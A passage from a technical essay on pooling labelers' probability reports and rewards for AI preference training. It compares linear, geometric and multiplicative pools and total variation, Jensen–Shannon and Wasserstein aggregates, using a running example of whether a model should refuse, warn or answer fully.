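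The constant S_i makes the probabilities sum to 1. To produce a full ranking, the model draws the first place with this formula, removes the winner, and repeats this with the remaining answers until all are ranked (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). If B's report comes from such a model, the probability that B ranks refusing first, the warning second and the full answer last is 0.60 × 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.45.

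Rewards can be combined with a scale of their own, which Park and colleagues also index by α:

R_α(a) = (1/α) log( Σ_i w_i e^(α R_i(a)) ).

At α = 0 this becomes the weighted average of the rewards. As α goes to −∞ it approaches the lowest reward that any labeler gives the answer, and as α goes to ∞ it approaches the highest. If the labelers' rewards share a common lower bound, pooling the reports gives the same distribution as aggregating the rewards and then applying the Plackett–Luce formula (Theorem 4.3).

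That assumption is too weak. Suppose there are two answers and two labelers with equal weights. The first labeler has rewards (0, 0) and the second has rewards (2, 0), so both have a lowest reward of 0. Their reports are (0.50, 0.50) and (0.88, 0.12). The two routes give the first answer these probabilities:

| α | Pooling the reports | Aggregating the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.81 | 0.50 |
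| −1 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| ∞ | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The routes agree only at α = 0, and elsewhere they move in opposite directions. At α = −∞, pooling uses each answer's lowest probability, which is 0.50 for the first and 0.12 for the second, so it strongly favors the first. The lowest reward is 0 for both answers, so the reward rule scores them equally.

The cause is the constant S_i. Since e^(R_i(a)) equals S_i P_i(a), the reward rule gives

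e^(R_α(a)) = ( Σ_i w_i S_i^α P_i(a)^α )^(1/α).

This is a power mean of the reports in which labeler i's weight is w_i S_i^α instead of w_i. In the example, S is 2 for the first labeler and 8.39 for the second, so at α = 1 the second labeler counts about 4.2 times as much. The proof of Theorem 4.3 refers to a common upper bound, although the theorem states a lower bound, and then treats the constants S_i as equal, which neither bound implies. Shifting the second labeler's rewards to (0, −2) gives both labelers a highest reward of 0, but the reward rule at α = 1 then yields 0.64, while pooling still yields 0.69.

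The theorem does hold for every α when all the S_i are equal. At α = 0 it holds even when they differ, because the constants multiply every answer's geometric average by the same factor, which rescaling removes.

This matters in practice because preference data do not determine S_i. Under the Plackett–Luce model, only differences between rewards affect a labeler's choices, so adding 3 to all of a labeler's rewards leaves the fit unchanged but multiplies S_i by about 20. The overall level of a fitted model's rewards, and therefore S_i, depends on its training or on a convention the developer adopts.

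One natural convention is to shift each labeler's rewards so that they average zero over the list. For the example reports, this gives constants of 4.1 for A, 3.8 for B and 8.7 for C. At α = 1, C gets 52% of the weight and the reward rule gives (0.317, 0.218, 0.465). This ranks the full answer first with 46.5%, whereas the linear pool of the same reports ranks refusing first with 44%.

A developer who wants the two routes to agree can subtract log S_i from each labeler's rewards, which turns them into the logarithms of the reports. This is easy for a list of three answers but not feasible for a reward model that scores any possible text, because S_i would then be a sum over all texts.

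### Choosing between the two routes

When the two routes disagree, pooling the reports at α = 1 has the clearer meaning. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a population as a mixture of Plackett–Luce labelers, so the population's preference is the average of its members' choice probabilities. In the two-labeler example, 0.69 is how often a randomly chosen labeler would pick the first answer. The reward rule gives 0.81 because it counts the second labeler about four times in that average, and the only reason for the extra weight is the level of that labeler's rewards.

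The geometric pool has a different advantage when the list of answers changes. In the Plackett–Luce model, the ratio between two answers' probabilities doesn't depend on which other answers are available, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose A, B and C all follow the model and the developer deletes "answer fully". Their reports over the remaining two answers become (0.78, 0.22), (0.67, 0.33) and (0.05, 0.95).

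With three answers, the linear pool gives refusing 44% and the warning 23%. With the third answer deleted, it gives refusing 49.8% and the warning 50.2%, so the winner changes even though no labeler has changed their mind about either answer. This happens because C gave most of the probability to the deleted answer, so deleting it makes C's preference between the other two count in full. In the geometric pool, the warning leads by about 1.4 to 1 in both cases. The geometric average of Plackett–Luce labelers is another Plackett–Luce chooser, whose reward for each answer is the average of theirs. This is the part of Theorem 4.3 that holds without extra conditions.

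A developer who averages several labelers' reward models, and wants a model that answers in proportion to e^R, has therefore chosen the geometric pool, including its sensitivity to very low probabilities. C's 1% for refusing becomes a reward 4.4 lower than C's reward for the full answer, and a probability of 0.1% would lower the refusal's reward by another 2.3.

### Evidence from trained models

Park and colleagues applied the reward rule to their three reward models for summaries and printed sample summaries for five values of α. The summaries differ, but without a measured comparison, the paper does not show which α works best. The experiment used no probability reports, so it also did not test the pooling formula or its supposed equivalence to the reward rule. The paper's last revision, dated May 27, 2024, contains both theorems in the form described here.

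*GTAlign* (2025) trained language models with reinforcement learning on four different rewards: the user's welfare, the model's welfare, a linear combination of the two, and a Cobb–Douglas combination, which raises each score to a power and multiplies the results. The Cobb–Douglas reward consistently achieved the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks.

This is a reason to test rules other than the plain average, but it gives little evidence about α. The two welfare scores belong to a user and an assistant, not to a group of labelers. The Cobb–Douglas rule is also outside the family above. It averages the logarithms of the rewards, whereas the reward rule at α = 0 averages the rewards themselves, which corresponds to averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.

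*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the geometric case. Three language models, each aligned toward a different human-scored attribute, hold beliefs over two candidate answers to a prompt. In every round, each model's reference is the weighted geometric average of the other models' current beliefs. Before any training, the paper predicts that the answer with the largest weighted sum of human scores will win. This sum is the reward-side counterpart of the geometric average, so the experiment tests the link between the two, but only at the value of α where Theorem 4.3 needs no extra condition.

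Much also depends on how a developer turns a model into a report. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text it produces one at a time. The logarithms of these products can differ by tens of units between a short answer and a long one, which would put nearly all the belief on one answer. The experiment therefore uses the average log-probability per token. It also rescales each attribute's scores to the same spread, so that no attribute counts for more just because annotators used a wider scale. At α = 0, the level of a labeler's rewards has no effect but their spread does, so doubling all of C's rewards would double C's weight in the average.

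## Whether a report states a belief or a preference

A labeler who assigns 70% to an answer may mean one of at least three things. The number may be a belief that the answer has a 70% chance of being correct. It may be a strength of preference, meaning that the labeler would pick the answer from the list 70% of the time, which is how the Plackett–Luce model treats a report. Or it may be a desired frequency, meaning the AI should give this answer 70% of the time.

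Suppose two labelers both give 70% to the same one of two answers. If 70% is how often they want that answer given, the aggregate should be 70%. If it is how strongly they prefer the answer, 70% is again the natural aggregate, since one person's preference doesn't strengthen the other's. If it is their belief that the answer is correct, the aggregate depends on their evidence. Two labelers who read the same encyclopedia entry have one piece of evidence between them, so the aggregate should stay at 70%. If they consulted separate sources, it should be higher.

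Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that when labelers have independent evidence and share a starting point of 50%, the developer should multiply their odds. Here, two reports of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, combine to give 49 to 9, or 84%. With any other shared starting point, the developer also has to divide the product by the starting odds to avoid counting the starting point twice. Averaging suits beliefs that are alternatives, as when each labeler has answered a different reading of an ambiguous prompt.

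Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, similarly distinguish between aggregates meant to find the truth and those meant to represent people fairly. They conclude that fairness can justify the linear pool but the search for truth can't. To find the truth, they favor the geometric pool when people share their information and the multiplicative pool when each person's information is private. The multiplicative pool multiplies the labelers' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to 1. For the example reports, it gives (0.18, 0.48, 0.34) if the labelers initially considered all three answers equally likely. It ranks the answers in the same order as the geometric pool but gives the warning a larger lead.

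Choices between pairs also may not show how strongly labelers prefer one option. A natural goal is to recover the average of the labelers' rewards, but Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no method can always do this from such choices, even with unlimited data and only two labelers. Suppose one labeler's reward is 10 higher for X than for Y, and the other's is 5 higher for Y than for X. A randomly chosen labeler then picks X 50.3% of the time. If the first gap were 20, the figure would still be 50.3%, although the average gap would rise from 2.5 to 7.5. Reports contain the missing information in principle, but the first labeler would have to distinguish 99.995% from 99.9999998%.

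RLHF rarely separates reports of belief from reports of preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each pair of answers has one stable probability of the first being preferred, and that disagreement between labelers is noise around it. This comes close to treating reports as beliefs, because it supposes a fact that labelers can get right or wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) models preferences as dependent on what a labeler thinks the model will be able to do after training. Labeler C may favor the full answer because C expects accurate instructions, and A may favor refusing because A expects mistakes. Evidence about the model's accuracy could then bring their reports closer without changing what either values.

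### Conditions on the aggregate

One condition used to compare opinion pools is unanimity preservation, which requires the aggregate to equal the labelers' reports whenever all the reports are identical. The linear and geometric pools meet it, but the multiplicative pool doesn't. The condition suits reports of preferences and desired frequencies, but it suits reports of beliefs only when the labelers have the same information. In Dietrich and List's example, climate experts each reach 90% from separate private evidence, so the group should be more than 90% sure.

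Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), also discuss a stricter version that applies to any event, meaning any set of answers. If all labelers give an event the same probability, the aggregate must too. The linear pool meets this condition but the geometric pool doesn't. In their example, two people each give "no rain" 50%. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. The geometric pool gives "no rain" 51.5%, which the book rounds to 0.52.

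Eventwise independence requires the aggregate's probability for an event to depend only on the labelers' probabilities for that event. So how C divides 0.99 between the warning and the full answer should not affect the aggregate's probability of refusing. The linear pool meets this condition because it averages the labelers' probabilities for the event. The geometric pool violates it because its rescaling step divides by a total that depends on every answer. Dietrich and List defend the condition as democratic, since only opinions on an issue decide that issue, but they doubt that it makes sense for artificial events such as "snow or wind".

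External Bayesianity requires that, when everyone receives the same new evidence, the result is the same whether the labelers update their reports before pooling or the developer updates the aggregate afterwards. Suppose the three labelers learn that "answer fully" is not the correct answer. If each labeler updates first, the effect is the same as deleting that answer, and refusing gets 49.8% in the linear pool. If the developer pools first, refusing gets 65.5%. The geometric pool gives refusing 42% in both cases.

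Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts against the linear pool. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and a newspaper then reports that it did. The one who expected the win now has the better record and should get more weight. By a theorem they credit to Raiffa, the exact adjustment is to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence, then rescale. Labelers A and B each gave 0.90 to "not the full answer" and C gave 0.20, so their weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The linear pool of the updated reports is then 65.5%, the same as when the developer pools before updating.

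This defense works only for beliefs. If the developer drops "answer fully" because the model cannot give a full answer, C has not been wrong about anything, so there is no reason to cut C's weight to 0.10.

The last condition is that if reports are plain votes, and a vote represents a desired frequency, each answer's pooled probability should equal its share of the votes. Among the power pools, only the linear pool meets this condition.

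| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity on the whole report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unanimity on a single event | Yes | No | No |
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity | No, unless one labeler has all the weight | Yes | No |
| Vote shares | Yes | Undefined | Undefined |

If one labeler receives private evidence, a multiplicative pool gives the same result whether that labeler updates before pooling or the group updates afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools have this property.

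### Why three answers single out the linear pool

When the list has at least three answers, linear pools are the only pools that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Aczél and Wagner proved this in 1980, and McConway in 1981.

The reason is fairly simple. Let D_E be the function that turns the labelers' probabilities for event E into the aggregate's probability. Suppose the labelers give answer a the probabilities x = (x_1, …, x_n), answer b the probabilities y, and answer c the rest. The aggregate's probability for "a or b" must be the sum of its probabilities for a and b, so

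D_ab(x + y) = D_a(x) + D_b(y).

Unanimity preservation means that an answer gets 0 if every labeler gives it 0. Setting y = 0 therefore shows that D_ab equals D_a, and setting x = 0 shows that D_ab equals D_b. If we call this shared function D, then D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). Any nonnegative function with this property must be a weighted sum of the labelers' probabilities. Unanimity preservation also makes the weights sum to 1.

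The argument doesn't work with only two answers, because a labeler's probability for one determines the probability for the other (y = 1 − x). For the same reason, the geometric pool also satisfies both conditions in this case.

Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pool can satisfy unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together unless it always copies one labeler. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* notes that the same kinds of conditions lead to the linear pool for probabilities, which can give weight to several labelers, but to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments.

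### Merging and duplicating answers

Eventwise independence matters in practice because someone has to decide how finely to divide the list of options. Merging the warning and the full answer into a single option, "answer", leaves refusing at 43.7% in the linear pool but lowers it from 27.5% to 24.7% in the geometric pool.

Before rescaling, refusing has a geometric average of 0.161 in both versions. The warning and the full answer average 0.225 and 0.200, for a total of 0.425. When they are merged, the labelers give the combined option 0.30, 0.40 and 0.99, which average 0.492. The total is lower when the options are separate because the labelers disagree about how to answer. A and B prefer the warning by 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, while C prefers the full answer by about 4 to 1. Splitting the option makes this disagreement count against answering at all. If all three labelers had divided their probability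 between the warning and the full answer in the same ratio, merging would change nothing.

Near-duplicate answers can have the same effect. Language models usually write the answers on the list, and they often produce several versions of one answer. Suppose the list contains two differently worded refusals. A splits 0.70 between them as 0.60 and 0.10, B splits 0.60 as 0.10 and 0.50, and C splits 0.01 equally. The geometric pool's total for refusing falls from 27.5% to 23.4%. The linear pool's total stays at 43.7%, as eventwise independence guarantees, but the two refusals get 23.5% and 20.2%, so a developer who takes only the most probable answer would now choose the full answer, at 33.3%.

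This assumes that labelers split a fixed amount of probability between the duplicates, as they should if they are stating beliefs or desired frequencies. If they are stating strengths of preference under the Plackett–Luce model, a duplicate has the same reward as the original and so gets the same probability. A's report becomes (0.41, 0.41, 0.12, 0.06), and A's total for refusing rises to 82%. The linear pool's total for refusing rises from 43.7% to 53.1%, and the geometric pool's from 27.5% to 43.2%. No pooling rule that uses only these reports can detect that two of the answers are nearly the same.

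Procaccia and colleagues find the same weakness in standard RLHF. Its fitted rewards rank answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, so an answer that beats a duplicated rival moves up. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and prove that near-duplicates then have little effect on the fitted rewards. In their case study, which used one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. Their method requires a measure of how similar two answers are, which probability reports don't contain.

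### Scoring rules and the pools that match them

When reports state beliefs, how a developer rewards accuracy can determine which pool to use. A scoring rule pays a labeler based on the report and the correct answer. The rule is proper if labelers maximize their expected payment only by reporting what they believe. If answer a is correct, the quadratic rule pays 2P(a) − Σ_b P(b)² and the logarithmic rule pays log P(a).

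If A submits C's numbers while believing A's own, A loses an average of 0.97 under the quadratic rule, which is the squared Euclidean distance between A and C, and 2.78 under the logarithmic rule, which is KL(A‖C). In general, the expected loss from reporting q while believing P is a Bregman divergence D_φ(P, q), where φ(P) is an honest labeler's expected payment.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* uses this link to match each proper scoring rule with the pool q that minimizes the weighted average of D_φ(q, P_i). The quadratic rule gives the linear pool, and the logarithmic rule gives the geometric pool.

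The paper also proves a guarantee. Imagine a contractor who has to submit one report, for which a client pays by a proper scoring rule. The contractor consults A, B and C and pays each of them a third of what the same rule awards their own report. The contractor's profit depends on the report submitted and on which answer is correct:

| Scoring rule | Report submitted | "Refuse" correct | Warning correct | Full answer correct |
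|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Linear pool | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | Geometric pool | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Logarithmic | Geometric pool | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Logarithmic | Linear pool | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

With the matching pool, the profit is the same whichever answer is correct, and every other report has a lower minimum profit. The profit equals the average divergence from the pool to the reports, so it is positive unless everyone agrees. It is also how much better the pool scores than the labelers do on average.

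The guarantee requires that someone eventually learns the correct answer. A developer can find out whether a program passes its tests or whether an event happened by June, but no later event will show whether refusing a mildly dangerous request was correct. The developer could score A's report against another labeler's choice, but this would reward A for predicting what other people choose, not for stating A's own preference. Without an outcome, the linear and geometric pools still minimize their divergences, but the contractor's profit is undefined, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either pool.

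### Evidence from forecasting

Most of the evidence about which pool works best comes from forecasting, because the outcomes become known. Neyman and Roughgarden cite two earlier studies in which the geometric pool performed very well on real forecasts. Tammet and colleagues cite tournament studies in which averaging the forecasters' log-odds and then pushing the result further from 50% improved scores. This makes sense if forecasters hold different evidence.

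Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pools of language models on yes-or-no questions about future events. They took 70 forecasters from a public benchmark, with forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026, and arranged them into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they identified the model with the best Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). They then checked whether any two weaker models could match it together, which gave 1,121 pairs.

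They used half of each group's questions to fit weights and the other half to test the results. The simple rules used equal weights.

| Rule | Groups where a pair matched or beat the best model | Groups with a pair within 5% | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
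| Log-odds, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 4.1% | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Average log-odds (geometric pool) | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

With equal weights, the linear and geometric pools performed about equally well. The linear pool matched the best model slightly more often, and the geometric pool came within 5% slightly more often. Fitting the weights made a much larger difference, especially for the linear pool.

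The fitted linear rule isn't strictly a linear pool because its weights need not sum to 1. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, two forecasts of 80% would combine to 72%, so the rule doesn't always preserve unanimous forecasts. It can therefore correct a bias toward yes in the models as well as combine their forecasts. In a control experiment, recalibrating single models could not generally explain the gains.

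The fitted linear rule matched or beat the best model's calibration for 68.9% of pairs, against 26.0% for fitted log-odds and 27.9% for average log-odds. Larger pools added little. The rule succeeded in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five. The gains were larger on finance questions than on politics questions, perhaps because the best finance models scored 0.210 to 0.247, not much better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

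The result for 11 of 16 groups is somewhat inflated, because a group counts as a success if any one of its many pairs did well on the test questions. A developer who had to choose a pair in advance would do worse. The main experiment also split related sub-questions at random, so related ones may have ended up in both halves, which would help the fitted rules.

These findings should carry over reasonably well to factual prompts with answers that a developer can check, although the forecasters were models, not human labelers. They are much less informative about preferences, because fitting weights requires known outcomes and preferences have none. The experiments also used only yes-or-no questions, so they could not reveal the problems with merging and duplicates that arise on longer lists of answers. Pushing the average further from 50% makes sense only when labelers have separate evidence.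 If every labeler wants the model to refuse 70% of the time, a model that refuses 84% of the time does not match any labeler's preference.

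## Total variation, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances

Researchers who compare how people and language models answer the same question often use the total variation, Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein distance instead of KL. All three are symmetric and stay finite when a report contains zeros, so a developer who uses one of them doesn't have to choose a direction or smooth the reports. Each can also take the place of D in the aggregation rule, but the aggregates differ widely:

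| Measure | Largest possible value | True metric? | Aggregate of the example reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | Yes | Many distributions tie |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | log 2, about 0.69 | No | (0.431, 0.265, 0.304) |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.83 | Yes | Almost exactly B's report |
| Wasserstein-1 | 2 | Yes | B's report, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Wasserstein-2 | 2 | Yes | Mostly between the listed answers |

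The two Wasserstein rows place refusing, the warning and the full answer at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The Wasserstein-2 aggregate minimizes the sum of the squared distances.

### Total variation

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − q(a)|.

Total variation is half the ℓ1 distance, so the two always lead to the same aggregate. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) explains. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answer. A and B are 0.10 apart, and each is 0.70 from C.

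Total variation does not treat zeros specially, which can be a drawback. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, give the example of someone who wants three countries to get 10%, 40% and 50% of the time at a conference. A schedule of 0%, 45% and 55% is only 0.10 away in total variation, although the first country gets no time. They suggest instead judging a compromise by the smallest ratio of an option's actual share to the share the person wanted for it, which is zero here.

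The developer can find the aggregate by first considering each answer separately. Raising q(a) brings it closer to the labelers who gave the answer a higher probability and takes it further from those who gave it a lower one. The total distance is therefore smallest at the median, which is 0.60 for refusing, 0.20 for the warning and 0.10 for the full answer. These medians sum to only 0.90, so the developer must distribute another 0.10 among the answers.

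Raising any of the three answers above its median moves it away from two labelers and toward one. The extra 0.10 therefore adds the same amount to the total wherever it goes, as long as no answer rises above the highest report for it. Every distribution with refusing at 0.60–0.70, the warning at 0.20–0.30 and the full answer at 0.10–0.20 has a total of 0.80, and no distribution does better. A's and B's own reports are both in this set. (With two answers and an odd number of equally weighted labelers, the medians always sum to 1 and the aggregate is unique.)

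The developer needs a rule for choosing among the tied distributions. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) study the same problem in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, where people each propose how to divide a budget. They choose the tied distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most even one. Here it is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which is also the tied distribution closest to the linear pool in squared distance.

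C has little influence on this result. Without C, the tied set would be the same except that the full answer's probability would be fixed at 0.10, so C's report only allows that probability to be up to 0.10 higher. If C softened the report to (0.30, 0.19, 0.51), the tied set would not change, whereas the linear pool's probability of refusing would rise from 43.7% to 53.3%.

### Why a metric favors the majority

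Freeman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a hundred people want the whole budget to go to one project and ninety-nine want it to go to another. Minimizing the total ℓ1 distance gives everything to the first project, although the plain average is close to an even split. When people vote among three or more answers, the answer with the most votes gets all the probability even if it has no majority, so if the votes split 40%, 35% and 25%, the first answer gets 100%.

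If labelers with more than half the total weight submit the same report, the triangle inequality implies that this report minimizes the weighted sum of distances to all labelers' reports. Moving the aggregate a distance d away from it adds d to each of their distances and reduces every other labeler's distance by at most d. Because the majority has more weight, the sum rises. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, call this a threshold effect and point out that it holds for medians in any metric space.

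Being a true metric is therefore not an advantage in itself when the aim is to represent every labeler. Minimizing the sum of a metric's distances to the labelers' reports gives something like a median, so a majority that gives the same report determines the result alone. Minimizing the sum of squared distances usually gives something more like an average. Euclidean distance, for example, returns the majority's shared report, but squaring it gives the linear pool.

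### Jensen–Shannon divergence and distance

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

JS(P, q) = ½ KL(P‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (P + q)/2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric in P and q. Neither of its KL terms can become infinite, because the midpoint of P and q is positive wherever either distribution is. Nielsen (2019) lists these properties in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, along with the upper limit of log 2, which the divergence reaches when the distributions share no answer. The limit is 1 in base-2 logarithms.

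The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. The square root is a metric but the divergence isn't, as the example reports show:

| | A to B | B to C | A to C through B | A to C directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.007 | 0.347 | 0.354 | 0.375 |
| Distance | 0.083 | 0.589 | 0.673 | 0.612 |

Papers don't always make clear whether they mean the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Jensen–Shannon distance. Nielsen uses the abbreviation JSD for the divergence, while *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses it for the distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) also uses the distance, and notes in a footnote that the divergence is more common.

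No formula gives the aggregate that minimizes the total divergence directly. Setting the derivatives equal across answers, as for the linear pool, shows that q must be proportional to the weighted geometric average of the midpoints (P_i + q)/2. But the midpoints depend on q, so the developer has to approach the solution step by step:

1. Start with the linear pool as the current aggregate.
2. Average each labeler's report with the current aggregate.
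3. Take the geometric pool of these averages as the new aggregate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the aggregate stops changing.

This is Nielsen's iteration for equal weights. On the example reports, it proceeds as follows:

| Round | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.246 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.259 | 0.309 |
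| Limit | 0.431 | 0.265 | 0.304 |

The error in the warning's probability falls by almost half each round. *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids* (2010) proves that iterations of this kind converge to a unique solution at about this rate for a wider family of divergences that includes Jensen–Shannon.

Step 3 uses a geometric pool, but no labeler can veto an answer, because each midpoint contains half of the current aggregate. If C moves the last 1% from refusing to the warning, the aggregate probability of refusing falls only from 43.1% to 42.5%.

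### What the upper limit does to outlying reports

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, so a labeler adds at most 0.69 times their weight to the total, even if they disagree completely with the aggregate. This limits the effect of a single extreme report, but it can also leave a minority's judgments with little influence on the aggregate.

Suppose nine labelers vote for X and one votes for Y. Minimizing the sum of KL(P_i‖q) over labelers gives the linear pool, which assigns Y 10%. Minimizing the sum of Jensen–Shannon divergences, where the dissenter's loss stays below 0.69, assigns Y only 0.2%. With two votes for X and one for Y, it assigns X 77%, compared with 67% under the linear pool.

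An upper limit doesn't produce this effect by itself, because squared Euclidean distance never exceeds 2 between two distributions and still gives Y the full 10%. Under squared distance, moving the aggregate slightly away from the nine X voters' report adds almost nothing to their loss, so one dissenter can pull the aggregate some way. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, their loss grows in proportion to the size of the move, even when the move is small.

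Minimizing the total distance instead of the total divergence favors the majority more strongly. Because the distance is a metric, X gets 100% whenever a majority votes for it. On the example reports, the aggregate comes within about a percentage point of B's report, and the full answer falls from 30% to about 10%. Taking the square root gives small disagreements more weight. Reducing a divergence from 0.01 to 0 shortens the distance by 0.1, while reducing one from 0.36 to 0.35 shortens it by less than 0.01. The total is therefore smallest when the aggregate closely matches A and B and stays far from C.

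A developer who reports "the Jensen–Shannon aggregate" has to state which of the two totals the procedure minimized. (The same caution applies to the Hellinger distance, whose square gives the power pool at α = 1/2.)

### Wasserstein-1 on ordered answers

None of these measures uses the order of the answers. If a labeler is certain that the model should refuse, a model that always answers with a warning is as far from the labeler's judgment as one that always answers fully. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) makes this point about scales such as earthquake magnitude and proposes comparing cumulative probabilities instead.

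The cumulative probability F_P(j) is the probability that P gives to answer j or any earlier answer. If answer j sits at position x_j on a line, the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is

W₁(P, q) = Σ_j |F_P(j) − F_q(j)| (x_{j+1} − x_j),

where j runs from the first answer to the second-to-last. The result is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Turning A's report into B's requires moving 0.10 from refusing to the warning, one step away, so W₁(A, B) = 0.10. From A to C it is 1.39, and from B to C it is 1.29.

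The largest possible Wasserstein distance is the length of the scale, here 2. *ChronoCulture* (2026) divides by this length so that distances are comparable across questions with different numbers of options.

To find the aggregate, a developer can treat each cumulative probability separately, because the formula adds one term for each. The total for each term is smallest at the median:

| Labeler | Refuse | Refuse or answer with a warning |
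|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Refusing therefore gets 0.60, the warning gets 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and the full answer gets the remaining 0.10, which is the same as B's report. Unlike the medians under total variation, these medians need no correction, because each labeler's cumulative probabilities rise along the list and end at 1, and so do their medians. Carlier and colleagues prove that the median curve always minimizes the total, and that the solution is unique unless some group of labelers has exactly half the weight.

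The distances between the answers don't affect this aggregate. Each gap x_{j+1} − x_j multiplies one term of the sum, and the median minimizes that term whatever the gap is. A developer therefore only has to order the answers, not decide how much worse the full answer is than the warning.

Carlier and colleagues also prove that moving the aggregate arbitrarily far requires corrupting reports with about half the total weight. The theorem concerns unbounded scales, so it has little bearing on a list of three answers, but the threshold effect still applies there. C can report any distribution that gives refusing at most 0.60 and the first two answers together at most 0.90 without changing the aggregate.

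Laraki and Varloot consider this lack of diversity the rule's main drawback. When the labelers' cumulative curves don't cross, the aggregate is always one labeler's report. That happens here, because A's curve is never below B's and B's is never below C's. Laraki and Varloot also propose a rule that gives each labeler influence in proportion to their weight. If two of three equally weighted labelers are certain of one answer and the third is certain of another, the median rule gives the third labeler's answer zero probability, while the proportional rule gives it one third.

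### Wasserstein-2 and answers that are not on the list

Wasserstein-2 is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. On a line, the aggregate that minimizes the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein-2 distances to the labelers' distributions is found by taking the weighted average of their quantiles. A labeler's quantile at level t is the position where their cumulative probability first reaches t. At t = 0.5, A and B are at position 0 (refuse) and C is at position 2 (answer fully), so with equal weights the average is 2/3.

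Repeating this for every level gives the whole aggregate:

| Range of t | A | B | C | Average position | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |

Positions that match none of the three answers hold 79% of the probability. That may be acceptable for temperatures, but a model can't give an answer two thirds of the way from a refusal to a warning unless someone writes it.

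If the developer allows only the listed answers, each average moves to the nearest one, and the best distribution is (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The warning gets 70%, more than any labeler gave it. In a simpler case, one labeler votes for refusing and another for answering fully. Wasserstein-2 then puts all the probability on the warning, which neither chose.

The result also depends on the spacing. If the warning sits at position 1.5, closer to the full answer, the same procedure gives (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and refusing has the highest probability. The developer would need a reason to prefer one spacing to the other, and there is none in the reports.

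### When the answers have an order

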